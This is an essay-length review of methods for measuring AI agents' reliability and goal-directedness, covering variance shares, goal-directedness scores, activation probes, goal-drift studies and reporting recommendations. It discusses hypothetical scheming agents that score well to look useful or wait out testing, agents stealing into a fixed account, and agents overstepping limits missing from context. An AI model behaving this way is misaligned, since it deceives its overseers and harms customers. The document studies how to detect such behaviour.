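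None of these corrections can recover behaviour that never appears in the sample. If an agent deletes a customer's files in one run out of 1,000 on a particular task, the chance of seeing this at least once in 30 runs is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03

About 97% of the time, the researchers would see no deletions, so the behaviour would add nothing to the squared bias or the variance. If they did see one, they would estimate the rate at one in 30 or more, which is at least 33 times the true rate. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that more runs on a question can reveal rare answers. A company that gave the agent this task a million times should expect about 1,000 deletions.

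## What evidence bears on goals directly

Repeating one task a million times would show how often an agent deletes a customer's files, but not whether it is trying to. Testing that requires changing the circumstances. An agent that is trying to delete the files should look for another way if its usual command stops working, and should look for the files if someone moves them to another folder. An agent that deletes them by mistake has no reason to do either.

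*Position* (2026) calls for benchmarks that make controlled changes of this kind, to distinguish AI agents whose results look equivalent. The benchmarks would measure an AI's norm of reaction, meaning how its behavior varies with its conditions, and test whether a single aim accounts for it.

### Closing a door

Two agents run a hypothetical maze with cheese in its east room. The direct route is four steps east through a door, and a detour takes eight steps. Agent A always takes four steps east, and Agent B works out the shortest open route to the cheese. Each agent has a motor fault in one run out of ten that stops it at the start. Both agents get the cheese in 90% of runs and fail the same way in the rest, so each has a variance share of 0.90.

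If the door is then closed, agent A walks into it every time, while agent B takes the detour and still succeeds in 90% of runs. Agent A's variance share drops to 0, so by this measure it is now perfectly coherent, even though it only repeats four steps.

The closed door rules out a fixed list of moves, but agent B might be heading for the east room and not for the cheese. Moving the cheese to the west room would settle that. The table adds an agent C, which always heads for the east room:

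| Runs that reach the cheese | A: four steps east | B: heads for the cheese | C: heads for the east room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Door closed | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Cheese moved west | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Agent C resembles the video-game agent that kept running to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin.

Another test is to change the reward. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites a distinction from psychology between habits, which are relatively insensitive to an outcome's value, and goal-directed behaviour, which depends on it. An animal that fetches cheese because it wants food should stop if the cheese goes bad, while one acting from habit may carry on.

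### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness in terms of prediction. For example, a mouse is goal-directed toward cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves better by supposing that it wants the cheese than by assuming that it moves at random.

The hypothesis doesn't require a perfect mouse. For a single decision, it gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the utility that the action would bring and β is how strongly the mouse favours better actions. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that predicts the mouse's moves best, and then calculate

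goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(probability under random choice)]

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction therefore gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time. It would score 0.69 if the cheese were always on the left, so the measure can distinguish a goal from a habit only if the circumstances vary.

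Unlike error-incoherence, this approach lets researchers test goals that the makers never intended, such as getting a company's money into a particular account. They can also search a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. The more random moves they mixed into an agent's behaviour, the closer its score fell to zero, both for the intended goal and for any other goal based on position. Scatter was evidence against a goal here, as Johnston argued, but the scattered moves mattered to all the goals they considered.

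The score depends heavily on which variables the researchers record. An agent that favours one bank account may score low if nobody records the account number. A low score means the recorded variables contain little evidence of a goal, but the agent may still have one. A program that always prints the same sentence is maximally goal-directed towards printing it, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in applying the measure to a language model's own text. The score can also change in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that merely correlate with them, but they leave this to later work.

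### How much of its ability a system uses

One way to meet RobertM's objection about inability is to measure ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

Their tests use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10% each time. To test how well a model measures, the researchers first ask it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulate the towers that a model with those estimation errors would build if it always chose the pair it judged tallest.

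Suppose random towers average 15 cm, towers built with full use of the model's ability would average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.2/2, or 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of.

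Taking too few measurements leads to scattered errors, so some of the scatter here comes from weak pursuit of the given goal. A model that is bad at measuring would also produce scattered errors, so the scatter alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Comparing what the model did with what it is able to do separates the two explanations.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order also held on a test in which a tower of blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests a fairly stable property, although all the tasks involved blocks. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A low score may mean that training has taught the model to finish quickly, and a scheming model could score 1 in order to look useful.

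### Looking inside the system

Both of these measures use only behaviour as evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues also examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid and chose one step at a time.

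Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This suggests it was responding to the layout and not to a few familiar patterns. It also handled an intermediate goal, reaching the end in every run of a maze where it first had to fetch a key to open a door.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In the maze without the door, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so an evaluation that recorded only success would have missed nearly all of this behavior there.

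The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to see how the model represented the grid. The better kind of probe identified roughly 70 to 75% of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, fewer than two steps from its true position. The researchers then checked each move against both this reconstructed map and the real grid. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the model's mistakes may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

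That is a promising way to separate wrong beliefs from wrong aims, but the evidence is still weak. There are only four possible moves, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Over all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices slightly better than the map did (86.9% versus 82.5%). Changing the model's activations changed its choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once, so it is unclear whether the information the probes found guides the moves.

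Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success in changing behaviour by intervening inside a model. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, as it wrote programs from a list of small jobs. They used pairs of prompts that shared the first two jobs and differed in the third. Just before the model began the third job, they made 250 of its attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) use the other prompt's list. The model then wrote code for the other prompt's third job about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts called for different programming languages.

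The same instruction therefore produced different code to suit the circumstances, as a goal should. But the model kept retrieving the goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward from step to step. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that this counts as having a goal if the system only has to represent the goal whenever it acts on it, but not if a goal has to be one continuously maintained state. The retrieval also fits the earlier suggestion that a goal a model happens to write down early in a run could guide the rest of the run.

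These goals were written in the prompt, and it is harder to find a goal that nobody wrote. The researchers also applied their method to a model further trained to give risky financial advice. Just before the model replied to a question about a marriage, the readout described advice to take drastic action. They offer this as an illustration, not a measured result.

### Keeping a goal over long runs

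Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profits, while news stories and emails promoted a competing one, such as cutting emissions. No stock served both goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was following.

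All four models drifted to some extent, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. With a plainly stated goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 (out of 1) when the goal was profit, but only from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. An agent that had simply lost track of its goal should drift about equally in both directions, so the difference suggests that the models lean towards lower emissions, unless the messages on that side were more persuasive.

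*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and most varied considerably from run to run. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments. Menon and colleagues point out that resistance to drift also has a drawback, since it would help a deceptive agent keep to its own goal.

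Current models stay on task for much longer. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), Bai, Jian and colleagues had agents build video games from scratch, which took about 1,000 model calls per game. A language model reviewed samples of each agent's work from every quarter of the run. It judged that 96 to 100% of the sampled operations by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 served the assigned task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end (91.4%, down from 100%), but nearly all the departures still served the goal and typically resulted from changes approved along the way.

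This is some evidence against the idea that an AI will get distracted by French poetry in the middle of a long job. Players rarely preferred Kimi K3's games even though it had stayed on task, so its failures must have had other causes. But nobody was tempting these agents to do anything else. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a more dramatic kind of failure in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for earlier text.

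The game-building study also shows why drift is hard to define, since a change of plan can be either drift or sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still have no agreed criterion for telling the two apart.

### Restating the goal before a mistake

An agent may fail late in a long run because thousands of later words have weakened the influence of its instructions, because it didn't look for information it needed, or because it chose badly despite having everything in view. One proposal for separating these causes is to return to the point just before the wrong decision and restate the goal or safety rule. If the agent now decides correctly, it had lost track of that goal or rule. If it still fails, the tester explicitly offers it a way to ask for more information. Failure after both steps would point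 to wrong values.

The proposal includes the prediction that lost context causes most of the scatter in long runs. Nobody seems to have tested this on the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected. The closest experiment is in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), where agents worked from shortened records of their earlier context. Agents never overstepped their limits when the shortened record included those limits, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out. Restoring a missing limit prevented the violation in the same task.

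In that experiment the rule had disappeared from the text, whereas the proposal concerns rules that are still there but no longer have much effect. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents something similar to what the proposal describes, in which the agent acts on outdated information even though the current information is present.

A proper test would need a control. Suppose an agent decides wrongly in 40 of 100 continuations from the same saved point. If a reminder cuts this to 5, while an unrelated message of the same length leaves it near 40, the reminder's content made the difference. This wouldn't prove that the agent's values are sound, because a reminder could also alert a scheming agent to what its developers are checking. Errors that persist after the reminder wouldn't prove that its values are wrong either, since the agent may lack a skill the task requires,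 such as long division.

### The observer's choice of description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop another mouse from eating it, and the same behaviour fits all of these descriptions. On this view, a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

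They doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

Behaviour never picks out a single description, as the objection says, but descriptions that fit the same runs usually predict different behaviour in some other situation. Replacing the cheese with bread, for example, would show whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or is just hungry. That test is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the mouse will raid the bread bin. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that beliefs aren't meaningless just because there may be limits to how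 exactly we can pin them down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a measure such as MacDermott's makes the interpretation explicit, because anyone using it has to specify the candidate goals.

The experiment with 1,000 networks is also less discouraging than it looks, because its classifiers had only raw weights, and networks that do the same job can have very different weights. Sen Sharma and colleagues examined activations while one model worked on a task, and could often predict what it would do next. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. For safety, the practical question is often whether the money will still reach the same account after the bank blocks the usual route, and an experiment can answer that whatever we call the agent's goal.

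### The variance share as a screen

Tests like these take much more work than rerunning a benchmark, so an easy way to choose which failures to investigate would be useful. A failure that recurs in every run is a natural candidate, but on a single pass-or-fail task, you can already identify it from the pass rate.

The pooled variance share is a poor way to choose which agents to investigate. Suppose two agents each attempt 500 tasks and always fail the same 20. The first passes each of the other 480 tasks 99% of the time and has a pooled share of 0.19. The second passes each of them 80% of the time and has a share of 0.66. Both have the same 20 recurring failures to investigate, but the second agent's higher share makes it look much less in need of investigation.

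A list of recurring failures still needs sorting, because many will come from faulty tests or missing skills. The list would also miss the agent that steals only from unguarded accounts. To catch that agent, someone has to compare the failed runs, notice that the money always went to the same account, and then test what the agent does when that account is closed.

Once researchers can run such tests, the variance share adds almost nothing to the evidence about goals. It may still help an outsider who can see only published averages, such as pass@1 and pass@2. A low share is then a reason to ask the developer which tasks keep failing and what the agent does on them.

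## Which absolute quantities to report

Most benchmarks publish little besides averages, so outsiders have to rely on those. An absolute quantity, meaning a rate, variance or loss in its own units, would often be more useful to them than a share. Medical researchers have already had to decide what to publish alongside two popular shares of variance, and much of their reasoning applies to AI agents.

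### How medicine supplemented two shares

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of one question, such as 20 trials of the same drug. The results differ partly by chance, because each trial has a limited number of patients, and partly because the drug really works better in some places than in others. A popular statistic called I² gives the real differences as a fraction of the whole:

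I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the drug's true effect between trials, and σ² is the typical variance due to chance within a trial.

Larger trials have a smaller σ², so they raise I² even when the drug's effect varies no more than before. *Undue reliance on I² in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) showed this with a meta-analysis of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. As the researchers simulated the same trials with more patients, up to 64 times the original number, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimates of τ² moved randomly between 0.008 and 0.028. In 99 real meta-analyses, I² also rose with study size after they adjusted for τ. Error-incoherence has a similar fault, since it can approach 1 when squared bias shrinks, even if scatter does not increase.

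Rücker and colleagues recommend judging τ² instead. Its square root, τ, is on the same scale as the outcome, so reviewers can decide in advance how much variation is too much. For instance, they might decide not to combine trials in which a drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 0.8, 1 and 1.25, which corresponds to a τ of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale these analyses use.

A prediction interval uses τ to give a range for the drug's true effect in a new, similar trial. If τ is known precisely, the range is roughly the average effect plus or minus 2τ. Suppose two drugs both lower blood pressure by 10 points on average and both have an I² of 80%. For one, τ² is 1 and σ² is 0.25, so the effect in a new trial should be between 8 and 12 points. For the other, τ² is 36 and σ² is 9, so the range is −2 to 22 points, and the drug may do harm in some places. A doctor needs to know about this difference,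 which I² doesn't show.

This advice has spread slowly. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of the meta-analyses it examined reported τ or τ². *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan* (McKenzie, 2024), a set of training slides for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, lists the prediction interval among the new methods in Cochrane's software. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* recommends keeping I² and reporting τ and a prediction interval alongside it.

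Clinical researchers faced much the same problem with the intraclass correlation (ICC), where people correspond to items and repeated tests to runs. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that researchers can raise the ICC by choosing participants whose ages differ more, without measuring any more accurately.

The usual companion to the ICC is the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is how much one person's score typically varies between tests. *Three dimensional evaluation of posture in standing with the PosturePrint* calls the ICC a relative measure of reliability and the SEM an absolute one, and gives the formula

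SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

where SD is the standard deviation of everybody's scores. Suppose a grip-strength test has an SEM of 2 kg. Among athletes of similar strength, with an SD of 4 kg, the ICC is 0.75. In a mixed group with an SD of 10 kg it is 0.96. The test is equally accurate in both groups, and the SEM is 2 kg in both.

Clinicians can also use the SEM to interpret one patient's results. *Reliability of Concentric, Eccentric and Isometric Knee Extension and Flexion* describes it as a band of confidence around an individual's score. *Modernising tactile acuity assessment*, a study of touch tests, calculates the smallest change that is unlikely to be measurement error as 1.96 × √2 × SEM. For the grip test, that is about 5.5 kg, so a patient who gains 3 kg may not have improved.

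For an agent that passes or fails, the SEM is the square root of its average variance between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues already recommend reporting that variance along with accuracy and the ICC.

### Existing measures for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes twelve measures, one of which, outcome consistency, is close to an absolute quantity. If p is an agent's pass rate on a task, then

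outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over tasks

Outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the average variance between runs, because 1 − (2p − 1)² equals 4p(1 − p). Readers can therefore calculate the variance from it. For example, an outcome consistency of 0.64 means an average variance of 0.09 and an 18% chance that two runs of the same task give different results.

The weakness of outcome consistency is that an agent that never completes a task (p = 0) scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. This is partly deliberate, because the study is designed to measure consistency separately from accuracy. But outcome consistency also makes up a ninth of the study's overall reliability score, so an agent that always fails gets full credit for that ninth.

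The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly across these releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The study suggests that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Small models could also score higher partly because they fail more consistently. A small model with a 10% chance of passing each task has an outcome consistency of 0.64, while a larger one with a 60% chance has only 0.04.

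Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With K runs, the estimate is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, so with five runs, a task that an agent passes half the time (p = 0.5) gets about 0.2 instead of 0.

The probability that k runs all succeed, often written pass^k, is the average of pᵏ over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Constant failure scores zero. An agent that passes every task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, while one that always passes the same 90% of its tasks and fails the rest scores 90%. Researchers can estimate pass^k for each task as the fraction of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent passes four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.6. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found a clear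 gap between how often models solved a task at least once and how often they solved it every time.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also include this probability among their measures in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, and they would count a run as a success only if it has no harmful side effects. The measure still treats all failures alike, and it means little unless k matches a number from real use, such as the number of invoices in a batch.

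Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is concerned with how precisely a benchmark can compare two models. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from having one sample of questions and not another. For a model's average score on N questions with K runs each,

(standard error)² = (variance of pass rates between questions) / N + (average variance between runs) / (N × K)

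More runs reduce only the prediction noise, while more questions also reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually the larger source when both models answered the same questions, so averaging over several runs helps a lot. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, a simple comparison of single runs can detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

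On CRUXEval, another programming test, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The amount of each kind of noise and its share of the total therefore depended on the temperature setting, so anyone who reports them should report the temperature too. Wang's numbers are useful for deciding whether one model really scored higher than another, but not for working out how either model fails.

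### Six things to report

The table lists six things a developer could publish about an agent. In the formulas, p is the pass rate on an item, and qⱼ is the probability that a run on that item fails in way j.

| Quantity | Formula | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias and variance, with intervals | averages of (1 − p)² and p(1 − p) | Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the variance; adding squared bias is a new proposal |
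| Pass rates across items | a count of items at each value of p | Wang recommends publishing results for every question |
| Serious outcomes | the rate of each one per run, and the sum of rate × severity | Pan and colleagues, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*; listing every rate separately is a new proposal |
| Failing in the same way | average of the sum of qⱼ² | A new proposal |
| Failures per step | failures / steps taken | A new proposal, based on Pan and colleagues' advice to measure exposure |
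| Covariance of failures between copies | P(both fail) − P(one fails) × P(the other fails) | A new proposal, based on Pan and colleagues' warning about shared failures |

Reporting squared bias and variance separately lets readers see whether a rise in error-incoherence from one model to the next came from higher variance or lower squared bias. To get a 95% interval for each, researchers can resample the items with replacement a few thousand times, recalculate both numbers each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. Researchers can't determine the cause of a failure from either number.

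A count of items at each pass rate is useful for finding tasks that an agent never completes, which averages can hide. Its main weakness is that a few runs give only a rough estimate of each item's pass rate. With five runs, an agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing every run, and so looking perfectly reliable on that task.

These counts could also help explain trends in error-incoherence. Wang found that for a model with an average pass rate of m, the beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m fits the spread of pass rates well. Under that distribution, half of the total variance lies between items, so the ICC is 0.5 and error-incoherence is m/2. If a model's average pass rate improved from 50% to 90%, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, even though its variance between runs would fall from 0.125 to 0.045. The distribution is only an approximation,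 and the ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues measured lie on both sides of 0.5. Still, someone who sees error-incoherence rise with capability should first check whether it rose by more than m/2 predicts.

Serious outcomes need their own rates because an average counts a deleted database the same as a misspelled file name. Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* does the same, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 runs then scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99, and so does an agent with one high-severity violation in 100 runs. The study keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes, but its safety score can hide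 them too. Publishing the rate of each outcome before any weighting avoids this.

The chance that two runs fail in the same way is closer than error-incoherence to what most people would mean by consistent failure. Suppose an agent fails a task in 20% of runs. The chance that two runs both fail is 4%, whatever the failures look like. If one bug causes every failure, the chance that both runs fail in the same way is also 4%. With two equally common bugs it is 2%, and if every failure is different it is close to zero. Somebody has to sort the failures into kinds, and the estimate depends on how finely they do it, so they should define the kinds before looking at the results. Comparing failures across tasks is also useful, since an agent that steals once from each of 50 customers might never fail the same task twice.

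A failure rate per step lets us compare short tasks with long ones. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of ruining the task at each step, it will complete about 90% of 100-step tasks but only about 37% of 1,000-step tasks, although it is no more erratic on the longer ones. Pan and colleagues use 479 records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests in California to show why the distance driven matters. Ranking four companies by the number of events would give a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

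Steps differ in size, so an agent that divides its work into smaller steps will appear to improve. The rate may also change during a run, so developers should report it separately for early and late steps. Failures can also cluster, which makes ordinary intervals too narrow. In the data on cars, Waymo seemed to be reducing its events per mile by about 2% a month, but after Pan and colleagues allowed for clustering, they could no longer distinguish this trend from zero.

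The covariance of failures matters to anybody who runs many copies of an agent at once. If each of n copies fails with probability f, and every pair has covariance c, then

variance of the number of failures = n × f(1 − f) + n(n − 1) × c

With 1,000 copies and a failure rate of 1%, we should expect ten failures. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so 30 failures would be extremely unlikely. A covariance of only 0.001 between each pair of copies raises the standard deviation to about 32. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' separate failure rates to find the chance that all of them fail.

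To measure the covariance between copies, researchers have to run them at the same time, because runs on different days will miss the effects of a shared server fault or of messages between copies. A positive covariance doesn't show that copies share an aim, since they may have had the same hard task or the same broken tool.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Most serious outcomes will be too rare to appear in an ordinary test, but a test with no incidents still limits how common they can be. If an outcome has probability r in each of n independent runs, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

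(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives

r ≈ 3/n

If 30 runs pass without a deleted file, the true rate of deletion could still be as high as about 10%, by the statistical rule of three. After 3,000 such runs, it could still be 0.1%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, confirming that rate from flights alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe.

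The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations people care about. Repeating a few tasks many times makes the rule less reliable. Suppose an agent deletes files every time it gets a certain kind of task, and 2% of tasks are of that kind. A test with 100 tasks has a 13% chance of including none of them, in which case 30 runs of each task will produce 3,000 runs without a deletion. If an outcome depends on the task in this way, n should be the number of tasks, not the number of runs, which gives an upper bound of 3% instead of 0.1%. No number of test runs gives a useful bound for a schemer that waits until testing is over.

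### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose a company tests two agents on paying invoices. It runs each agent 30 times on each of 100 invoices, for 3,000 runs per agent. Every run takes 50 steps.

Agent A always fails on the same ten invoices, which are in foreign currencies. It leaves them unpaid, which costs $20 in staff time. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice, in one of ten equally common ways. Nine of these cost $20 each. The tenth sends the money to the wrong account and costs $2,000.

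The table shows typical results, with 95% intervals in brackets where they are useful.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% (84–96%) | 90% (89–91%) |
| Squared bias | 0.10 (0.04–0.16) | 0.010 (0.008–0.012) |
| Variance | 0 | 0.090 (0.081–0.099) |
| Invoices paid in every run, some runs, no runs | 90, 0, 10 | 4, 96, 0 |
| Five runs in a row all succeed | 90% | 59% |
| Money sent to a wrong account, per run | None seen (below 0.1% on these invoices) | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) |
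| Expected loss per run | $2.00 | $21.80 |
| Two runs on an invoice fail in the same way | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures per 1,000 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of failures between two copies | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.90 |

The rest of the table suggests that agent A has a more ordinary problem than the consistent wrong goal one might infer from error-incoherence alone. It fails on ten particular invoices, and a developer who reads them will soon notice the foreign currencies. Until somebody fixes this, the company can send such invoices to a person. Retrying or running a second copy as a backup won't help, because each run fails on the same invoices.

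A second attempt would raise agent B's success rate to 99% if failures were easy to spot and reverse. But one run in 100 sends money to the wrong account, and these errors make up $20 of the $21.80 average cost per run, so the company should have somebody confirm the account before agent B pays. Agent A's expected loss on these invoices could be as high as about $4, because a test of this size can't rule out one wrong payment per 1,000 runs.

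The agents have the same number of failures per step, but this number is useful only for agent B. If its failures come from small risks at every step, doubling the length of the job would reduce its success rate to 81%. Agent A's failures depend on the currency, so a longer job would not change its success rate. That rate also has a much wider interval, because the evidence amounts to ten bad invoices out of 100. The company could narrow the interval by testing new invoices, but not by repeating the old ones.

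Suppose someone looks up agent B's 30 wrong payments and finds that they all went to the same account. Every number in the table stays the same, including the error-incoherence of 0.90. The row for wrong payments would give someone a reason to check where the payments went, and then to test what agent B does when that account is closed.

### Task sets, units and severity

Absolute quantities depend on the choice of tasks, as shares do, and sometimes more. If the company adds 100 easy invoices that agent B always pays, the agent's average squared bias and variance both halve, while its error-incoherence stays at 0.90.

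Readers who have the results for each task can adjust absolute quantities to their own circumstances. A company with foreign currencies on 30% of its invoices can work out that agent A would succeed about 70% of the time, while agent B would still succeed 90% of the time. Nobody could calculate this from error-incoherences of 0 and 0.90. Wang recommends publishing benchmark results for every question, ideally with several runs of each. This would also let anyone remove a faulty test and recalculate.

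A harder objection is that absolute quantities have different units, so nobody can directly compare an error in dollars with an error in degrees. Shares became popular partly because they have no units. But researchers can often remove the units by dividing by something other than the total variation or error. *Modernising tactile acuity assessment* compared two tests of touch that had different units by giving each test's SEM as a percentage of its average score. Hansen and colleagues' measure of evolvability similarly divides by the squared average of a trait. For an agent that makes payments, the equivalent might be dollars lost per $1,000 handled.

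That is a ratio too, but its denominator doesn't shrink as the agent improves, so a smaller number means a smaller loss for the same amount of business. When two tasks have no sensible common denominator, such as a chemistry exam and a software repair, it is better to give two numbers than to force a comparison. Pass rates and the other probabilities in the table don't need a common denominator because they have no units, although a failure on one task may matter far more than a failure on another.

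Rating severity requires judgement, and judges disagree. In Messing's study, the choice of AI judge was the largest source of uncertainty in average safety ratings. In two applications, including safety ratings, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than they should have been because they ignored sources of variation such as the judge and the prompt. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt nearly halved the corrected standard error for safety, at nine times the cost.

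A plain failure rate still involves a judgement about severity, because it gives every failure the same weight. By that measure, the two agents in the example are equally good. Developers can instead publish the rate of each outcome first and their severity weights separately, so that a hospital and a games company can each apply their own weights.
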